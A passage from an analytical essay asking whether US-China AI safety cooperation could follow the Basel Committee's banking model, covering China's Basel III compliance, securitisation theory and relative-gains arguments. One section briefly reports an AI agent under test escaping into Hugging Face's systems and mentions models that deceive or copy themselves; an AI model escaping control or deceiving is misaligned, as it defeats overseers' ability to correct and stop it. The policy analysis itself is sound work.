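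The 2013 review also left out large parts of Chinese finance. The team excluded the three state-guaranteed "policy banks", which lend to carry out government plans and do not take deposits from the public. It also set aside wealth management products, which banks sold to savers as an alternative to deposits because the government capped deposit rates. The CBRC told the team that banks did not divide the risk in these products into layers or promise them emergency cash, so the team did not apply the rules on bundled loans to them.

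Wealth management products are part of shadow banking, which is lending outside the regulated banking system. *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (Knaack 2017) cites central bank data showing that shadow banking supplied 30 per cent of new credit in China in 2013, up from 23 per cent the year before. Strict rules for ordinary banks may have contributed to this growth by giving lenders a reason to do business elsewhere.

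So a high grade is evidence that China adopted the rules, but weak evidence that its banks were safe. The review contains one sign that the CBRC enforced its rules. Early in 2013, the CBRC ordered a medium-sized bank that had expanded too fast to reduce its risks by a deadline, and stopped it from opening branches in the meantime. But the CBRC chose this example itself when the review team asked what it had done.

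### Why China complied

The CBRC did little of what would be expected if technocratic insulation explained China's record: writing the rules with little direction from political leaders, applying the Committee's agreements fairly evenly and keeping to its plans when the leaders' priorities changed. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the main capital rules of 2012, which also let it decide when a bank's investment deserved easier treatment. Chinese banks normally had to apply a risk weight of 1,250 per cent to shares they owned in commercial companies, but the weight fell to 400 per cent if they had bought the shares for policy reasons with the State Council's special approval. The team found that such holdings were small and mostly dated from the rescue of state-owned companies in the early 2000s, so the exception did not lower China's grade.

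The leaders had also shown their control over the banks in 2009, when they delivered most of a 4 trillion yuan stimulus through bank lending to keep the economy growing through the financial crisis. Outstanding loans grew by 33 per cent in a year, which undid some of the progress supervisors had made in getting banks to lend on commercial grounds.

The timetable also changed with the leaders' priorities. In 2011 the CBRC announced that the largest banks had to meet the new capital requirements by the end of 2013 and the others by the end of 2016, well ahead of most of the world. Walter writes that the authorities retreated as growth slowed, moving the deadline to the end of 2018. In 2017 Knaack still gave the deadline as the end of 2016, but the 2013 review supports Walter, because it found that the Chinese rules followed the Committee's schedule.

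Knaack argues that self-interest led China to make its banking rules stricter than Basel III required. With the main safety buffer included, Basel III required banks to fund 7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets with common equity, the safest kind of capital, while China required 7.5 per cent. China also set a minimum of 4 per cent rather than 3 for the leverage ratio, which compares capital with all of a bank's assets without weighting them for risk. Knaack read internal journals of Chinese government research institutes and interviewed 12 regulators in China, Hong Kong, the United States and the European Union.

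He found, first, that China could comply easily. The government had put new capital into the banks shortly before the crisis, and it fixed interest rates so that the banks earned a comfortable margin on every loan. By September 2012 they already met all the Basel III capital requirements, while Western banks were still asking to be given years to adjust. The state also owned most of the major banks, so few bankers could object.

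Compliance also gave Chinese banks some credibility when they wanted to expand abroad. Foreign supervisors and investors had little reason to trust them, since the state both owned and regulated them and had rescued them twice since 1998. Knaack's main example is the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest bank. He writes that the Federal Reserve blocked its bid for the American business of Hong Kong's Bank of East Asia on prudential grounds in 2011, and that American regulators allowed the purchase in 2012, about when the CBRC issued its strict rules. The timing does not quite prove his point, because the Federal Reserve gave its approval in May, a month before the rules appeared. The approval also came days after American and Chinese ministers held their annual economic talks in Beijing, so diplomacy may have helped. But it depended on a finding that the Chinese authorities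 supervised the bank comprehensively, and a good reputation in Basel would have made that easier to believe.

Chinese regulators also wanted a good reputation for themselves. The Basel Committee has no voting shares, and Knaack thinks members gain influence there through the size of their markets or the respect of their colleagues. China's international banking business was still small, so its regulators needed that respect. One of them told him that the reaction of foreign colleagues was that "the Chinese regulators really made a lot of progress".

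Basel III was also useful to the CBRC and the central bank at home. Knaack describes a long struggle between officials who want more lending for local growth and technocrats who worry about inflation and bad debts. The stimulus had been a victory for the first group. Basel III gave the technocrats a respectable reason to restrain lending, and a foreign peer review made it more embarrassing for anyone to reverse their reforms. Chinese supervisors therefore joined the Basel Committee less insulated from politics than they hoped membership would make them.

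Walter, who interviewed Chinese officials and bankers, gives this domestic motive the most weight and adds a foreign one. The Chinese government blamed the crisis on lax regulation in rich countries and wanted them to adopt Basel III. It feared that if China hesitated, they would have an excuse not to. Walter thought this danger had receded by 2014, so China had less reason to stay ahead of the timetable.

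If China complies out of self-interest, it should comply less eagerly where compliance is burdensome and does little for its reputation. Knaack found such a case in the G20's effort to regulate shadow banking. Chinese officials and scholars argued that the international proposals did not suit China's circumstances, even as they praised Basel III. The same government and many of the same experts dealt with both subjects, so the difference is hard to attribute to how insulated they were from politics. It fits the self-interest explanation well, although Knaack calls his analysis of shadow banking preliminary.

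### Was the compliance real?

A government that wants a good reputation without the expense of real compliance would be tempted to adopt strict rules and not enforce them. Walter, in *Governing finance*, calls this "mock" compliance. He studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which came under intense pressure to adopt Western financial standards after the Asian crisis of 1997. Real compliance would have been very expensive for their companies, many of which belonged to a few families, so the governments, to varying degrees, complied only in appearance. Indonesian banks reported capital ratios of around 20 per cent in the years after the crisis, compared with about 12 per cent for American banks, but their figures left out many bad loans. Walter expects mock compliance where real compliance would be expensive for companies, the rule of law is weak, regulators lack capacity and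 a few owners control most firms.

China had practised mock compliance before. A 1995 law required its banks to meet the Basel minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, but Walter found extensive mock compliance over the following decade, with loose accounting for loans and very weak enforcement. The political economist Andreas Nölke has argued that China's adoption of Basel III was also mock compliance, intended to satisfy officials who wanted lending to continue.

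Knaack replies that Nölke's claim rests more on suspicion than on evidence, and he points to better accounting standards and closer peer review. The point about peer review is weak in Basel's case, because the 2013 team had no mandate to check how banks classified their loans. The argument that the banks had no need to cheat because they already had enough capital is also a little circular, since hidden bad loans would make the capital figures wrong. Officially, only 0.95 per cent of Chinese commercial banks' loans were non-performing at the end of 2012, three years after a huge lending boom. An American regulator told Knaack that everyone he knew viewed Chinese data with great scepticism, though he had no personal experience of the problem.

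Nobody has shown that China's Basel III rules were a sham, and the banks' improvement since 2002 was too large to be explained by accounting tricks alone. The state put money into the banks, and private investors bought their shares. Most likely, the rules on capital were real but relied on loan figures of uneven quality, and much risky lending moved to places where the rules did not apply. This pattern fits the view that China complied out of self-interest better than the view that the Committee's work was insulated from politics. The Committee inspected the text of the rules, and a government concerned with its reputation will take most care over what foreigners can inspect.

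### What this means for the first premise

China's record gives little support to the claim that banking cooperation worked because specialists were insulated from political leaders. G20 leaders got China its seat, the State Council approved its rules, and compliance weakened when the costs rose or China's leaders wanted something else. China cooperated because this helped its banks, its regulators and, for a time, its leaders.

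Insulation from politics may still have mattered in Basel. Walter describes the negotiations over capital standards as fairly technocratic and removed from politics, and the reviewers who gave the grades of 2013 and 2014 seem to have been comparing texts. If governments had bargained over the grades, a good one would have been less useful to a Chinese bank that wanted a licence in New York. On this reading, the reviewers needed some independence from politics to make compliance worthwhile, but the Chinese officials who complied needed much less.

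The case also weakens Daniel Drezner's prediction of rival standards. According to Knaack, Drezner expected China to have little incentive to converge on international rules, yet China went beyond them on bank capital. But China was new to international banking, with well-capitalised banks and a reputation to build, and it is not new to AI. A test that required Chinese developers to delay or weaken their best models would be more like the shadow banking rules, which Beijing received with little enthusiasm, than the bank capital rules.

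## How AI became a matter of national security

The third premise of the argument against a Basel for AI is that the United States and China now treat AI as a matter of national security. Officials in both countries describe it that way, but governments also talk about food security, and their agriculture ministries still meet foreign colleagues to discuss plant diseases. Judging the premise requires a way to tell whether a government only uses the language of security or has taken a subject out of ordinary politics.

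### How an issue becomes a security matter

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how a community comes to treat something as so dangerous that the usual rules no longer apply. Their approach, which other scholars call the Copenhagen School, leaves aside whether the danger is real. A speaker, usually a politician or official, claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", meaning whatever needs protection. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that people would not otherwise have tolerated. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the American way of life, and within seven weeks Congress had greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers.

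Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people sometimes act by speaking. *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction from E-International Relations, gives the examples of betting, promising and naming a ship. In the same way, a minister who calls something a security matter claims a right to deal with it by whatever means seem necessary. The claim can fail. According to Stritzel's *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), the Copenhagen School expects it to succeed more often when the speaker appeals to survival and urgency, has authority with the audience, and points to something that already looks threatening.

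Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the theory paid too little attention to the audience and to the circumstances in which a speaker addresses it. Stritzel objected that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters or when it has accepted a claim. The theory also fits badly when the speaker is a dictator, because people who are afraid to object have not really accepted the claim.

Balzacq and the political scientist Didier Bigo also doubted that speeches matter most. Bigo, who studied police forces and border guards in Europe, argued that databases, patrols and risk profiles had turned migration into a security matter without anyone declaring an emergency. If he is right, researchers should look less at what presidents say about AI than at which agencies deal with it, what tools they use and whom they let their staff meet. For example, a new vetting rule can stop a scientist at a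 testing laboratory from attending a conference, even if speeches about the AI race have changed nothing there.

Security framing also comes in degrees. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threats, risks and ordinary politics, using a scheme from research on climate policy. Speakers who present AI as a threat cite direct harm, often from a particular enemy, to justify secrecy and freedom from normal constraints. Those who present it as a risk cite conditions that could lead to harm, and call for precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics, people weigh AI against their other goals.

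Bank capital rules fit the description of risk well because capital is a safety margin. A government that saw AI as a risk would treat it much as supervisors treat the possible failure of a bank. The third premise therefore reduces the prospects of a Basel-style agreement on AI most if Washington and Beijing see AI as a threat, particularly if each sees the other as the enemy behind it.

### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

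The thing that needs protection is usually a state or a nation. When it is larger than one state, such as humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritization. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* because their school had concentrated on states and similar groups. The school had this focus because states can easily present one another as threats, while someone who speaks for all humanity has trouble finding an audience.

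In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears (2023) asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole species. No world government exists to take emergency measures, so the great powers have to agree on them. They may do so if their leaders think mainly about the danger to humanity rather than to their own nation. Otherwise, Sears argued, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and each power looks after itself. He expected the outcome to depend on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat.

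He studied the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case shows the mechanism. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work, but would give up its bombs only once inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments said atomic war threatened mankind, but neither would accept a period in which the other had the advantage.

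Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov compared the atomic talks with the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They blame the tendency of policymakers in a world of sovereign states to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent. Governments agreed on only weak measures against climate change in those years, even though the Cold War was ending and the great powers had less reason to fear one another than at any time since 1945. So better relations between Washington and Beijing would help, but would not guarantee joint action on AI.

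Some scholars doubt that macrosecuritization is desirable. Replying to an article by Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked in *Existential security* whether his approach would safeguard humanity or "globalise power". Their concern is reasonable, because emergency powers can be abused whether the emergency threatens one nation or all of humanity. For instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed mass surveillance as a way to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilisation.

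### What Americans say about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans frame AI in 25 texts from government bodies, technical experts and organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. American writers thus tended to discuss AI either as a risk that needs rules or as a contest with an enemy.

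Government bodies differed widely in how they wrote about AI. In President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 on safe AI, "regulation" made up 20 per cent of all the codes and "militarization" less than 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3 per cent and "militarization" 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. A statement by Secretary of State Antony Blinken at an event on AI and development in September 2024 identified no threat, no enemy and nothing in need of protection. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the differences mainly to each body's purpose. They also suspect that the first Trump administration spoke more of threats and the Biden administration more of risk, but they found too few examples to be sure.

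The experts mostly discussed risks to humanity. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes leading Chinese and Western scientists, described catastrophic risks and called for international governance. A one-sentence statement in 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In a widely read 2024 essay, however, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for protecting the "free world", led by the United States, from rivals such as China.

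The study usefully shows that there is no single American view, but its categories require judgement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's sentence as the language of threat, for example, although it refers to "mitigating" a "risk". Counting words also cannot show whether an audience accepted a claim or whether exceptional measures followed. Biden's order used mild language, but it required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that Congress passed during the Korean War. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells fairly point out that drug and aircraft makers file similar reports without anyone invoking national security. But Biden used a defence law for something quite routine because Congress had passed no ordinary law that let him demand such reports from AI companies.

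### Security in Chinese doctrine

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* could mean that models should not malfunction, that foreign powers should not sabotage them, or that the models should not endanger the Communist Party. This ambiguity makes it hard to count references to security in Chinese texts, or to tell when officials moved from one meaning to another.

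Chinese Communist Party doctrine makes it harder to keep AI safety out of politics. In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced a "holistic" concept of national security that covered culture, the economy and the environment as well as the armed forces, with the Party's hold on power as its foundation. Official lists of the fields it covers have since grown to about twenty and now include AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) describes all Chinese science and technology policy since 2012 as "comprehensive securitization".

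The same lists include finance. In April 2017 Xi told the Politburo that financial security was an important part of national security, yet Chinese supervisors kept adopting the Basel Committee's standards. So when officials call a subject a matter of national security, it does not mean that China will stop cooperating on it. Xi was mostly worried about debt and bank failures, which are risks as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells define the word. To judge China's AI policy, one has to know what danger officials have in mind.

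One danger is falling behind in AI. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This partly answers Stritzel's question about dictators. Chinese leaders need officials and business people across a huge country to put money and effort into AI, even though they do not need voters to approve emergency measures. Zeng traces the message to old anxieties about technological backwardness as well as to rivalry with other great powers. He warns that it could make Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the industry the government wants to promote.

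Another danger is the loss of political control. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT alarmed Chinese officials partly because they feared losing ground to the United States and partly because it might spread ideas that undermined the regime. The government responded by regulating generative AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates parts of the security requirements that China's main cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. The main risks they list include content that promotes the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Under these rules, companies must monitor what users type and suspend anyone who enters "illegal" or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

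These rules work without anyone declaring an emergency. They make protecting the Party's security a routine technical task, much as Bigo described for European borders. They also limit what China and the United States could standardise together, since no American agency could openly help to define content that harms China's image. But the same requirements call for companies to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, which are abilities that Western AI safety researchers also worry about.

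### The "AI Cold War"

Each country's security policy gives the other a reason to strengthen its own. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents that use the phrase "AI Cold War". They trace the phrase to an October 2018 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". Bremmer later called for a Geotechnology Stability Board.

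The publications that accept the idea of an AI cold war argue that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that it is spreading into every industry, and that software is harder to confine to one country than missiles. They also cite heavy investment by armed forces. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI aims for "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and the People's Liberation Army plans for "intelligentized warfare".

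Critics reply that Americans have exaggerated China's abilities, as they exaggerated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. One critic counted 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China. This objection has weakened. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and Americans saw how close freely downloadable Chinese models had come to their own (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

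A complaint about motives is better supported. American technology companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation and for public money, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission that mentioned China 696 times. A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. In the Copenhagen School's terms, some of the speakers were current and former company executives, and their audience was members of Congress, who could give the companies money and leave them unregulated.

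The most serious harm to technical cooperation may be the loss of personal contact. He and Heeks cite a congressional commission's 2019 hearing, which concluded that civilian academic collaboration with China could help China's armed forces. They also describe the "China Initiative", in which federal investigators pursued scientists suspected of hidden links to China. Critics accused the programme of racial profiling, and it frightened many researchers of Chinese descent. The Justice Department ended it in 2022, but Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She wants them to be able to discuss safety without worrying that doing so will make their next trip abroad more difficult. Bank supervisors came to trust one another through regular meetings, and AI experts cannot easily do the same if their own governments regard such meetings as suspicious.

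### From safety institutes to security institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work would not change, which was plausible because the institute already had close ties to the security services. In 2023 the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, was on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute.

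The American institute changed more. In November 2024, under Biden, it had set up a taskforce with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies to test models for dangers to national security. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and in the same statement promised that commercial AI would meet American national security standards. He told the centre to examine adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American products. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judging them less capable and less secure than American ones.

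The new names are weak evidence by themselves. Britain's reflected work already being done, and the American one was partly meant to signal a dislike of regulation. The change in duties matters more, because an agency that would have to represent the United States in any Basel Committee for AI must now look for faults in Chinese models. Bank supervisors also look for faults in foreign banks, but the Basel Committee's reviewers gave China a chance to correct its rules before they published a grade.

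In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao writes that they place AI safety "firmly within a national security framework", focus on cyber attacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use, and promote testing frontier models in cooperation with companies. Much of this is the ordinary work of an AI safety institute. A White House that regards tests for dangerous abilities as a security measure may well fund more of them, but it will also care more about who sees the results.

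Suspicion has spread to products. Xiao lists American restrictions on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of network-connected power inverters, and says that officials have considered security reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. Technicians apply most such measures case by case, and few need a presidential announcement.

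### How much of AI is a security matter

The third premise is true of some parts of AI and false of others. The American and Chinese governments have gone furthest in treating the means of building the most capable models as a security matter. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and both American parties accept the reason. Beijing treats dependence on foreign technology as a danger to the nation. In these cases speakers have named an enemy, the audience has agreed and exceptional measures have followed. Military AI hardly needed such persuasion, because armed forces have always treated their weapons as security matters.

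The American government has so far used the security argument more forcefully against Chinese companies than against American ones. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. But private companies still build the leading American models and sell them to the public.

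Xiao thinks the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs and education may be the least politically sensitive subjects for the two governments to discuss. Both countries mostly handle them as ordinary politics. But they are quite different from what the people who proposed a Basel for AI had in mind.

Misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals lies in between, because both governments call it a security matter but neither needs to regard the other as the enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national measures against such misuse can protect other countries too. If a government makes its developers limit what models will reveal about dangerous biology, it reduces every country's risk of an epidemic. Even a measure against China can have this effect, since a company that protects its models from Chinese spies also makes them harder for terrorists to steal.

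Officials cannot always keep AI safety separate from national security. If an institute finds that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations, the developer can learn from its report which safeguard to add, but a foreign army can also learn what the model could do in a war. A bank's capital ratio has much less military value, so bank supervisors could leave defence policy to others. AI testers who study cyber attacks would find that difficult even if their political leaders left them alone.

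### Loss of control as a shared threat

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it, seems the best candidate for macrosecuritization because no foreign government has to be the enemy. Wasil and Durgin collected warnings about it from China and the United States. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate that loss of control could come within a few years. Because Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that influential people in both countries have this fear, but not how many do.

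Political leaders have begun to use similar words. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control. China's banking regulator, the CBRC, used the same phrase in 2014, when it was also carefully following Basel III. It told banks to buy "secure and controllable" computer equipment. Foreign suppliers took this as an instruction to buy Chinese, and the regulator suspended the policy in 2015 after they protested. Xi may well mean that people must be able to stop a dangerous model, but Chinese officials have also used the phrase to mean freedom from foreign technology.

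In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao sees the incident as an argument for international cooperation, partly because a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agent. The model's role supports that argument less than it seems to, since anyone can download the model and nobody had to ask Beijing for help. Still, the incident gave the American and Chinese governments a recent example of an AI accident that involved no foreign attacker. In Sears's terms, it could change leaders' beliefs about the threat, even while the balance of power and domestic groups' interests continue to favour national security.

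So far, fear of AI itself has produced declarations and an agreement to talk, while fear of the other country has produced export controls and bans. The two fears can also combine, as when a leader who thinks advanced AI might escape human control concludes that his own country had better build it first because it will be careful. Sears's prediction that rivalry will win has therefore held up reasonably well, though the AI case is far from over.

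If leaders came to see loss of control as a threat to humanity, they would probably not leave it to technical officials. Presidents would want to negotiate the exceptional measures themselves, as they did with nuclear weapons, and the result would look more like arms control than the Basel Committee's work on banking rules. For specialists to cooperate quietly, governments must be worried enough to pay for tests and common rules, but not so alarmed that they stop trusting specialists with the work. Officials who describe loss of control as a risk to manage leave more room for this cooperation than those who warn of extinction.

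## Why rivals may refuse an exchange that benefits both

Even a government that trusts its specialists may have good reason to overrule them. An exchange of safety research can help both countries but help the rival more, and on a military subject the rival may be able to turn its larger gain into power. This risk is the best argument for the second premise, that technocratic insulation fails once governments treat a subject as a matter of national security. Specialists who can judge whether a test works are badly placed to judge how much stronger it would make a foreign army, so political leaders have a reason to take back the decision.

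Political scientists call the benefit a state gets from a deal its absolute gain. Its relative gain is that benefit compared with its rival's.

### Grieco's formula

In the 1980s Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod and other scholars argued that states could cooperate even though no world government enforces their promises. They worried mainly about cheating, which they studied using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Steven Miller gives typical payoffs in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). If both cooperate, each loses 1, and if both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5. Over three rounds, two players who always cooperated would lose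 only 3 each, while two who always defected would lose 15 each. An international institution can help states reach the better result by exposing cheats, as the RCAP does for bank capital rules.

Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that cheating was only part of the problem. He belonged to the realist school, which holds that states must look after their own survival because no higher authority will protect them. In his view, an honest partner can still become dangerous if it gains more from a deal and grows stronger as a result. Peer review would not remove this fear even if it caught all cheating.

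Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If the state would neither gain nor lose without the deal, it should accept when U is above zero.

Suppose a joint research project would bring the United States a gain of 4 and China a gain of 6. U for the United States is then 4 − 2k, so the United States accepts if k is below 2. If China would gain 12 and the American gain stayed at 4, U would be 4 − 8k, and the United States would accept only if k were below 0.5. China accepts both deals because the gap is in its favour.

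In general, the state that gains less accepts if k is below V/(W − V). Doubling both gains leaves this limit unchanged, so it does not make a lopsided deal acceptable. With a k of 10, a state accepts only if its rival's gain is less than 10 per cent larger than its own. If both governments are that sensitive to the gap, they will accept only a nearly equal exchange.

Grieco thought that even allies worry about a partner gaining more than they do. He expected states to worry more when the partner was an old adversary, when the issue was security rather than prosperity, and when the partner could easily convert its gains into power. The 1988 Basel Accord was a favourable case on all three counts, which may help to explain why Japan signed it even if, as Oatley and Nabors believed, American banks gained at the expense of Japanese ones.

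The formula states Grieco's argument precisely but is not evidence for it. Nobody can measure a government's k, so a scholar could explain any failed negotiation afterwards by saying k must have been high. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, also found that the formula did not match Grieco's own words. Grieco wrote that a state would stay out of an arrangement if its partners gained relatively more. But under the formula, a state with a k of 0.7 should accept a deal in which it gains 25 and its partner gains 60, because U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is above zero. The formula is more believable than Grieco's wording, because governments often sign unequal deals.

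Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state may resent an alliance that benefits its ally more, but it will still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. An AI accident could have the same effect. Suppose k is 1 and the deal brings gains of 4 to the state and 12 to its rival, so that U is −4. If refusing the deal led to an accident that caused each country a loss of 5, refusal would be worth −5 and the state should accept. But if the state lost 5 and its rival lost 10, the rival's larger loss would offset the state's own. Refusal would be worth zero, and the state would turn the deal down. Shared fear of a disaster, which Ian Bremmer's companies thought held financial cooperation together, therefore works best when the disaster would hurt both sides about equally.

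### Does the problem shrink with more states?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose there are ten states of equal importance, and two of them make a deal that brings gains of 4 and 6 while the other eight gain nothing. The first state falls 2 behind its partner but moves 4 ahead of everyone else. The average gain of the other nine is about 0.7, so if the first state compares itself with all of them, it should accept the deal however much weight (k) it gives to relative gains. If it refuses, others may make similar deals and leave it behind.

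This reply may not work for public goods, which benefit outsiders as well. A researcher made that objection in a master's dissertation, according to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. If all nine other states gained 6 from the deal, the first state would fall behind each of them and would again accept only with a k below 2. Some AI safety research is a public good of this kind, since a published method for keeping models under control would help countries that had contributed nothing. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) also challenged Snidal, arguing that his result depended on two inaccurate assumptions. Grieco complained that Snidal's model avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange between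 Grieco and his critics, with a further proof that he said did not need the assumptions Grieco disliked.

Even if Snidal is right, his argument is less reassuring about AI than about banking. The Basel Committee has many members, while the two leading countries in AI watch each other far more closely than they watch anyone else. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains might still matter when a few states are central.

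He also found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation much less when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments want to compare records of AI accidents and need a common definition of an accident. Each would do worse if it secretly used a different one.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, thought that Grieco's critics and supporters were asking the wrong question by arguing mostly about what states want. In his model, states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, especially whether force is a usable option. In the earlier deal with gains of 4 and 6, if the rival can use its lead to seize something worth 5 while losing little itself, the first state ends up worse off than if it had refused. If the rival would lose more than 5 by attacking,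 it has no reason to attack, and the first state keeps its gain of 4.

Miller draws a similar lesson from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The expectation of future rewards assumes that both players will survive to play again, which may not hold when one can eliminate the other. He also credits Powell with showing that the usual debate confuses cause and effect. A state's concern about relative gains results from a dangerous environment, so scholars must explain it rather than assume it.

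This makes k easier to think about for AI. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a full-scale war would be ruinous for both. A small Chinese gain that mattered only in such a war should therefore worry Washington less than the realists suggest. But a government risks much less by launching a cyber attack than by going to war, and governments already use cyber attacks against one another. Powell's model implies that k should be high for knowledge of how to break into a power station and low for knowledge of why a chatbot gives biased answers. Grieco called the model constructive but objected that it left out other sources of sensitivity. Leaders may distrust a rival, for instance, or fear that harmless knowledge will become dangerous later.

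The second premise assumes that a whole subject either is a security matter or isn't. If Powell is right, governments should judge each exchange by what a rival could do with the information.

### What a review discloses and what a test discloses

Reviewers of bank capital rules, such as the team that examined China in 2013, mostly read published law, and a foreign government could do very little harm with what they learn.

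Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system discloses much more. Experts must first write the tasks, and in dangerous biology, the tasks and their answers can reveal which steps are difficult and how to get past them. In cyber security, a realistic task may describe how a country's networks work and where they are weak.

Testers also need elicitation methods, which draw the best performance out of a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the same methods can make a model more useful to its owner. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks, and some developers have since written it into their models' standing instructions. So if one government gives a rival its best elicitation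 methods, it may also help the rival improve its models.

The scoring system can help a rival too. A military laboratory building a model to attack computer networks could use a good test to measure its progress. And if foreign testers get access to an unreleased model or to the computers that run the tests, they might copy something or tamper with it.

The comparison with banking is a little unfair, however, because it compares a review of rules with an inspection of a product. The closest thing in banking to testing a model is going through a bank's loans, which the Basel Committee leaves to national supervisors. An AI equivalent of the Committee's review would examine whether a country requires its developers to test for certain dangers and what they must do if a model fails. The reviewers would need to see the rules but not the test questions, the model or the scores. Such a review would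 have the weakness that Baoshang Bank exposed in the Chinese case, because a country could earn a high grade for its rules while its testers missed a dangerous model.

### Four areas of research and four risks

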